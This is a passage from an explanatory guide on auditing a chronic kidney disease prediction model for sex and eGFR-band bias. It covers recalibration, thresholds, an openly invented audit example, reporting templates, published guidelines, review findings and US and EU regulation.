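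A single curve for both sexes can create a new error. Suppose the lowest band's ratio of 1.20 came from ratios of 1.40 in women and 1.00 in men, with equal expected numbers. Raising everyone's predicted risk by a fifth would lower the ratio to 1.17 in women and 0.83 in men, even though the men's predictions were already right. Separate curves avoid this but need far more cases. The shared curve is itself uncertain here because the top band had only four outcomes. A straight line for f is therefore safer than a flexible one.

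Recalibration should not be expected to equalise error rates between groups. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated their synthetic models separately for each insurance group, calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs, but the largest gap between groups in sensitivity or false positive rate narrowed in 19 runs and widened in 28.

### Refitting the model

If the modelled relationship between eGFR and risk has the wrong shape, the developer can refit the model with a spline for eGFR and, with enough cases, let the curve differ between women and men. Refitting also changes the weights of other predictors. For example, age may have been a proxy for low kidney function, so its weight may fall, which lowers predictions for older people with normal eGFR.

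Correcting the outcomes before refitting can have similarly wide effects. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues accounted for the extra testing of people with diabetes in the UK Biobank study, the model's odds ratio for diabetes fell from about 2.0 to 1.5. The new model predicted higher risks for people without diabetes, whom doctors had tested less.

A refit can also improve performance for one sex and worsen it for the other. Watson and colleagues trained one version of their models with exact treatments and ethnic groups and another with broad categories. Overall performance was nearly identical, but the detailed version did better in women and worse in men. They suspect that the broad categories discarded information about breast cancer treatment. They compared F2 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, so we don't know whether calibration also differed.

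### The dispute over sex-specific thresholds

Changing the threshold changes who gets a referral but not the predictions. Lowering it for everyone finds more cases in both sexes and every eGFR band, but also produces more false alarms. Using a separate threshold for each sex is more controversial.

Supporters of separate thresholds can point to how reliably they narrow gaps in error rates. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, separate thresholds for insurance groups reduced the largest error-rate gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 percentage points to 22. Supporters can also argue that separate thresholds help when a hospital cannot change a supplier's software. If the software underestimates women's risk by a fifth, referring women at a predicted 8% means referring them at an actual 10%, the same as men.

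Opponents argue that equal error rates are the wrong goal when the predictions are correct, because equalizing the rates can mean referring women whose risk is well below the threshold. Using separate thresholds for women and men also requires the software to know each patient's sex, and Roy and colleagues say it needs explicit legal, ethical and clinical governance. Separate thresholds may not narrow the gap in error rates among future patients.

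The objection is convincing for a calibrated model, unless a missed case or an unnecessary referral does more harm to one sex than to the other. It is much weaker when the lower threshold compensates for a known error, although recalibration would do this more accurately. Suppose the model underestimates risk only in women with a low eGFR, where the O/E ratio is 1.5. With an 8% threshold, these women would still need an actual risk of 12% to be referred, while other women would need only 8%. The hospital would also have to remove the special threshold when the supplier corrects the software, or it would correct for the same error twice.

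### Collecting data, restricting use and withdrawal

The only real way to stabilize an unstable curve is to add more data. Watson and colleagues found that training on two hospitals instead of one improved performance overall and within subgroups. But the Michigan kidney injury study shows that women's data from one health system may not correct a model in another. The most useful new records come from the hospital's own patients in the affected sex and eGFR range.

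When measurement error is the problem, better tests may help more than adding patients. NIDDK supports using creatinine and cystatin C together when possible, especially near a decision limit. According to Lamb and colleagues, a cystatin C test costs about £3.80 in Britain and a creatinine test £0.43, so measuring cystatin C in the 200 patients in the invented audit's lowest band would cost about £760. A model developed with creatinine-based eGFR needs another calibration check before it is used with eGFR calculated from both markers.

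In the meantime, a hospital can stop using the model for the affected patients. Watson and colleagues recommend this when a model works for some populations but not others, and they consider their own models unsuitable for patients with abnormal blood tests at the start of treatment. The hospital still needs another way to decide care for the patients it excludes. In the invented audit, 60 of the 90 cases were in the lowest eGFR band, so switching the model off for that band without a replacement would exclude most of the people it was meant to find.

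Referring everyone in that band would work at least as well as using the model. The model flagged 160 of the 200 patients, 55 of them correctly, for a net benefit of 55/200 − (105/200)/9, or 0.217. Referring all 200 gives 60/200 − (140/200)/9, or 0.222. The difference is tiny, but the model evidently adds nothing for these patients at this threshold. The rule would apply equally to women and men with the same eGFR and leave the other bands unchanged. It would also send 40 more people, many of them older, to specialists.

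Withdrawing the model makes sense when it is worse than a simple policy for an important group, nobody can correct it soon, and restricting it would leave too few patients to justify keeping it. The model should be compared with whatever would replace it, because if doctors go back to testing mainly people with diabetes, some patients for whom the model worked badly may do even worse without it.

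### Auditing again on new patients

Every remedy except full withdrawal needs a repeat audit in patients whose outcomes were not used to fit the correction. Fitting f to a group of patients brings their O/E ratios close to 1 even if the original pattern was due to chance. The auditor should compare the old and corrected predictions in the same new patients and check both sexes and every band, including those that passed before.

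Continuous monitoring can give earlier warning but does not replace the audit. Roy and colleagues tested an alarm that tracked the error-rate gap between insurance groups. At its middle setting, the alarm detected 40 of 48 simulated deteriorations, after an average of about 3,000 patients. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three simulated cohorts, so a setting that works in one hospital may not suit another.

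Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the care they give can make correct predictions look too high. Suppose specialist care halves the risk of patients with a correct prediction of 20%. Only 10% of them will develop CKD, and the O/E ratio will be 0.5. Recalibrating to those outcomes would lower the predictions for similar patients in future, who might then miss out on the care that reduced the risk. To avoid this, the hospital can record the corrected model's predictions for a period without showing them to doctors, and audit the model on those patients before putting it into use.

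## Reporting the audit

An audit needs a written report with numbers as well as a verdict, so that the hospital can compare results if it corrects the model and audits it again, and other hospitals can judge whether to expect the same errors. The verdict "no significant bias by sex" could describe an audit of thousands of women or one with 20 cases.

### A template

An audit report should contain:

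1. The decision that the model supports, the threshold, the limits for an acceptable error, the protocol and any departures from it.
2. The number of eligible women and men, how many of each were lost to every exclusion, and how many lacked a laboratory value.
3. The planned groups, with exact eGFR limits and the eGFR equation. Unplanned groups go in a separate list, along with the total number of groups searched.
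4. Patients, expected outcomes and observed outcomes in every group.
5. Every measure with its confidence interval, and an interval for every difference between groups.
6. The minimum detectable difference for each main comparison, calculated before the auditor saw any results.
7. A calibration plot for each sex and a curve of the prediction error along eGFR for each sex, on matching scales.
8. The suspected cause of any error, with the evidence for and against it.
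9. The action taken, the person responsible for it and the date of the next audit.

Patients without an initial eGFR need their own line because they don't belong to any eGFR band. If 900 of 5,900 eligible women have no eGFR but only 400 of 5,400 men, the audit excludes 15% of the women and 7% of the men. The report should include how many of the excluded patients later developed CKD, so readers can judge whether they resembled the patients who stayed in.

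Readers need to know how many groups were searched because an O/E ratio of 1.5 is much stronger evidence in one of five planned groups than in the worst of 500.

### A results table

Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 men remain in the audit. The protocol's limits for the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio are 0.80 and 1.25, and the referral threshold is 10%.

| Group | Patients | Expected cases | Observed cases | O/E ratio (95% interval) | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Verdict on O/E ratio |
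|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 1.11 (1.05 to 1.18) | 80% (78 to 83) | Within limits |
| Women | 5,000 | 375 | 415 | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) | 78% (74 to 82) | Within limits |
| Men | 5,000 | 525 | 585 | 1.11 (1.03 to 1.20) | 82% (79 to 85) | Within limits |
| eGFR 60–74 | 2,000 | 500 | 680 | 1.36 (1.28 to 1.45) | 93% (91 to 95) | Risk underestimated |
| eGFR 75–89 | 3,000 | 300 | 246 | 0.82 (0.73 to 0.92) | 64% (58 to 70) | Inconclusive |
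| eGFR 90 or more | 5,000 | 100 | 74 | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.93) | 20% (11 to 29) | Inconclusive |
| Unplanned: eGFR 60–74, no diabetes | 1,200 | 250 | 365 | 1.46 (1.34 to 1.59) | 90% (87 to 93) | Test in new patients |

A full report would add columns for the calibration slope, AUC, specificity and net benefit, and would show women and men separately within each band. In the lowest band, the model predicted 210 cases of CKD among women and 290 among men, but 286 women and 394 men developed it. The ratio of observed to predicted cases is 1.36 for both, so the model underpredicts CKD in this band by the same proportion in women and men.

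The differences between the sexes need intervals too. Men's sensitivity was 4 percentage points higher than women's, with an interval from −1 to 9. The auditor had calculated in advance, from the expected number of cases, that the audit would probably detect a sensitivity gap of about 8 points, or an O/E ratio about 1.2 times as high in one sex as in the other.

Publishing the counts also lets others combine audits. Four hospitals with the same number of cases could halve the standard error by pooling their results, if they used the same model version, outcome and eGFR limits.

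### Three specimen sentences

For a difference found:

> Among patients with an initial eGFR of 60 to 74, the model predicted that 500 would develop CKD, but 680 did (O/E ratio 1.36, 95% interval 1.28 to 1.45), so the model underestimates their risk by more than the protocol allows.

For an important difference ruled out:

> The women's O/E ratio was 0.99 times the men's (95% interval 0.88 to 1.12). The interval lies within the protocol's limits of 0.80 and 1.25, which rules out an overall difference in calibration as large as those limits, but calibration could still differ by sex within particular eGFR bands.

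For an inconclusive comparison:

> Among patients with an initial eGFR of 90 or more, the women's O/E ratio was 0.89 times the men's (95% interval 0.55 to 1.45). There were only 24 cases in women and 50 in men, too few to show whether calibration differs by sex in this band.

The third sentence could add that the audit would probably have detected a difference only if one sex's ratio was at least 1.8 times the other's.

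### Reporting the cause and the action

A suspected cause can easily come to be treated as established when other people repeat it. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) state in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that DeepMind's kidney injury model performed worse for women because of the sex imbalance in its training data. That is a natural explanation, but the Michigan team tried to close the gap with more data from women, and this did not work among the veterans.

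An audit report can avoid this by stating the likely cause together with the check that supports it. For the invented audit, the report might read: "The same error appears in the developer's held-out patients, which suggests the model learned the wrong relationship between eGFR and risk. Errors in eGFR measurement remain possible because the hospital has not measured cystatin C."

The action should be just as specific. "We will monitor performance" doesn't commit anyone to a particular task or date. The report could instead read, "From 1 March, the clinic will refer every patient with an initial eGFR of 60 to 74. The head of nephrology will decide whether to adopt the recalibrated model after an audit of new patients in September."

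### The kidney model's two claims, rewritten

Nguycharoen reported no significant gender bias in the Emirati kidney model. The word "significant" suggests a statistical test of accuracy in women and men, but the evidence was a partial dependence plot, which uses no outcomes. The evidence supports a much narrower claim:

> Changing only the recorded sex had little effect on the model's average prediction. The study did not compare predictions with outcomes in women and men, so it does not show whether the model is equally accurate for both.

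Adding the number of cases in each sex would help, because there were too few to detect anything but a very large gap in sensitivity.

The claim of bias by initial eGFR needs a different correction, because the plot showed something the model should do:

On average, the model predicted a higher risk of CKD for patients with a low initial eGFR. This is the correct direction, because patients at the same hospital with a lower initial eGFR developed CKD much more often. The study did not test whether the predicted risks were too high or too low at any eGFR.

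The report should describe the two men with an eGFR just above 60 in a separate sentence: "The model classified two men with initial eGFRs of 60.1 and 61.8 as not having CKD, and both developed it, so a future audit should compare predictions with outcomes in everyone near the diagnostic limit." This wording keeps the most useful finding without presenting two selected errors as proof of a pattern.

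### What the guidelines require

Three sets of guidance cover much of the template. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 main items for papers that develop or evaluate a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. It replaces a 2015 version. Alderman and colleagues, in the STANDING Together project, make 29 recommendations on health datasets, 18 for people who create them and 11 for people who use them. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a set of questions for judging a study's methods, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating one.

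In PROBAST+AI, "bias" means a systematic error in a study's estimate of how well a model performs. A careful audit therefore has a low risk of bias even if it shows that the model underestimates women's risk.

The table lists the parts most relevant to an audit by sex and eGFR, with item numbers in brackets.

| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | STANDING Together | PROBAST+AI, evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
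| Choice of groups | Known health inequalities (3c) | Groups at risk, named in advance (2.2a); other groups (2.2e) | None |
| Patients in the data | Representativeness (5a); differences between demographic groups (20b) | Under-represented groups (2.2b) | Whether exclusions leave a representative dataset (1.3) |
| Inputs such as eGFR | Whether data preparation was similar across groups (7) | Differences in measurement between groups (1.3d) | Whether measurement was similar for everyone (2.1) |
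| Outcome | Whether assessment was consistent across groups (8a) | Labels at high risk of bias (1.3f) | Whether assessment was similar for everyone (3.2) |
| Missing values | How the analysis handled them (11); how many (20b) | Differences between groups (1.3c) | Whether the handling was appropriate (4.3) |
| Sample size | Justification for the study's size (10) | None | Whether the size was reasonable (4.2) |
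| Performance | Estimates with intervals, including key subgroups (23a) | Each group against the others and the whole, with uncertainty (2.2d) | Whether the measures were appropriate, such as calibration and net benefit (4.7) |
| Corrections | Recalibration for particular groups (12f); fairness methods (14) | Any change meant to alter performance across groups (2.2f) | None |
| Interpretation and action | Fairness (25); limitations (26) | Effects of dataset limitations (2.3a); plans to reduce risks (2.4a) | None |

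Collins and colleagues count 12 items as dealing with fairness. Two that the table omits, 8b and 9c, apply when assessing an outcome or an input requires judgement. The paper should then describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. In the Stanford audit, that description would have covered the two team members who made every judgement in the cancer wards.

Item 13 would have been useful in the Emirati case. It covers methods for dealing with a rare outcome, such as SMOTE, and any recalibration afterwards. PROBAST+AI also has a question on whether developers recalibrated after using such a method.

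TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts, which includes overall performance with confidence intervals but not subgroup results. An abstract can therefore satisfy every item without mentioning that the model fails in one group. Many readers see only the abstract, so an auditor who finds an important error should report it there.

Alderman and colleagues want a written reflection on each recommendation instead of a yes or no. They also regard an openly stated limitation as a strength. This is sensible because auditors might otherwise leave out a group with three cases to avoid an embarrassing result. They require a full description of any corrections but do not endorse fairness methods, because researchers are still debating whether those methods are valid.

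All three sets of guidance came from surveys and meetings of experts. They are therefore a good record of what specialists consider important, but they aren't evidence that following them helps audits catch more errors.

### The gap for continuous laboratory values

None of the three rules out an audit by eGFR, and STANDING Together comes closest to recommending one. Its definition of an attribute includes blood test results as an example. An auditor should name in advance the groups whose shared attributes have a known or suspected link to unequal health outcomes in the model's intended use, and patients with an eGFR just above 60 could easily qualify. But the longer list of attributes to consider when looking for unplanned groups is almost entirely social and demographic and contains no laboratory value.

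The only example of a key subgroup in item 23a of TRIPOD+AI is sociodemographic. The accompanying discussion also mentions subgroups defined by clinical attributes. An auditor can cite that discussion to justify including eGFR, but a developer who leaves eGFR out has still followed the checklist.

The guidance covers the analysis of continuous values in even less detail. TRIPOD+AI item 12b covers the functional form a model uses for each input, but only for papers that develop a model. PROBAST+AI likewise covers the handling of continuous predictors only in its development questions. For an evaluation, no item specifically requires the auditor to explain why a band ends at 75, to give a curve as well as bands, or to report how many cut points they tried. The guidance also sets no minimum number of cases for a subgroup.

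A paper could therefore report results for women and men with sound confidence intervals, omit results by eGFR, and still satisfy most people who apply the checklists. Journals could close much of this gap by also asking for performance across the range of any laboratory value that strongly affects the prediction or helps define the outcome, such as eGFR, which does both in a model of new CKD.

### How often published studies report this

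*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found no fairness metrics in the 45 prominent papers it reviewed. Missing data on sex was rarely the obstacle, since sex was a predictor in 33 of the papers and eight had separate models for women and men. Data on race or ethnicity were scarcer. Only 14 of the 23 papers on cardiovascular disease had any, and in 13 of those a single group made up more than half of the patients. The review also notes that researchers who use fairness metrics commonly report them without intervals.

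Those 45 papers were about prediction in general. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 272 papers on fairness in medical AI, where one would expect better practice.

| Feature | Papers out of 272 |
|---|---|
| Considered sex or gender | 153 (56%) |
| Considered race or ethnicity | 131 (48%) |
| Considered age | 85 (31%) |
| Did not specify any attribute | 25 (9%) |
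| Compared model performance between groups | 184 (68%) |
| Used calibration to assess fairness | 9 (3%) |

The last row is the most worrying. A hospital searching this literature for evidence that predictions are well calibrated in women would find very little. Some papers dealt with images or text, where calibration may have seemed less relevant, but more than half used ordinary tables of patient data.

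Researchers in 39 papers used methods that explain a model's predictions, mainly to see how much each variable contributed. These methods have the same weakness as Nguycharoen's plots when they are used without outcomes. Liu and colleagues also found that the causes of bias usually remained unclear and that few fairness studies covered kidney medicine.

They argue that researchers should look beyond the usual sensitive attributes, and give creatinine as one example. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score used to prioritise patients for liver transplants, relies on creatinine, which often understates kidney problems in women. A woman can therefore get a lower score than a man who is no sicker. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the review, again criticises the narrow range of attributes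 that researchers study.

These figures don't show whether the new guidance works. The search for the 45 papers was in November 2023, five months before TRIPOD+AI appeared, and the preprint covering the 272 papers came out in the same year as the checklist. Neither review counted audits by eGFR or any other laboratory band.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the most direct duty falls on the hospital or clinic that uses a model. It comes from section 92.210 of the federal rules in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), which implement the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination and were still in the government's online code in July 2026.

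The section covers "patient care decision support tools". DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, explains that these include any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so both a printed risk chart and a machine-learning model count. The rules also treat Medicare payments as federal assistance, so they apply to any provider that receives those payments.

CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, an unofficial copy of the section from February 2026, lists a provider's main duties. The provider must not use these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and then address the risk of discrimination from each tool.

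An eGFR band is not on that list. A kidney model that uses sex or age as an input clearly falls under the duty to identify tools. If a model uses eGFR but neither sex nor age directly, lawyers could argue over whether eGFR "measures" them, since the equation includes both. A hospital that searched only for inputs labelled "sex" would overlook a tool like the original MELD formula, which used creatinine and had no input for sex. The general ban could still apply to such a tool.

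The ban may also cover some eGFR errors indirectly. Patients with a low eGFR are mostly older, and some have a disability. If a model wrongly denies them referrals, the hospital may face a claim of age or disability discrimination, although a court would have to decide whether the error qualified. The audit report can help by describing the patients in the affected eGFR band.

Other US rules apply to the companies that supply the software. A 2024 federal rule on certified health records systems required developers to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they had assessed validity and fairness. It did not specifically require results by laboratory band. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check which still apply. It can also write its own request for subgroup results into the contract.

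The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction models as medical devices. Alderman and colleagues describe principles that the FDA published with the British and Canadian regulators in 2021, including that datasets should represent the intended patients. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices that recommended reporting performance in relevant subgroups. Such guidance is not legally binding. The subgroups are not limited to characteristics protected by discrimination law, so a manufacturer could report performance by eGFR band, but the guidance doesn't specifically recommend it.

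The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws for an auditor's purposes. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU device law. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety or could lead to unlawful discrimination. Where appropriate, their instructions must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people on whom it will be used. The Act does not mention laboratory bands, but the duty to look for health and safety biases can cover an underestimate of risk at low eGFR, because that error can harm patients whether or not it affects a protected group.

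As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.
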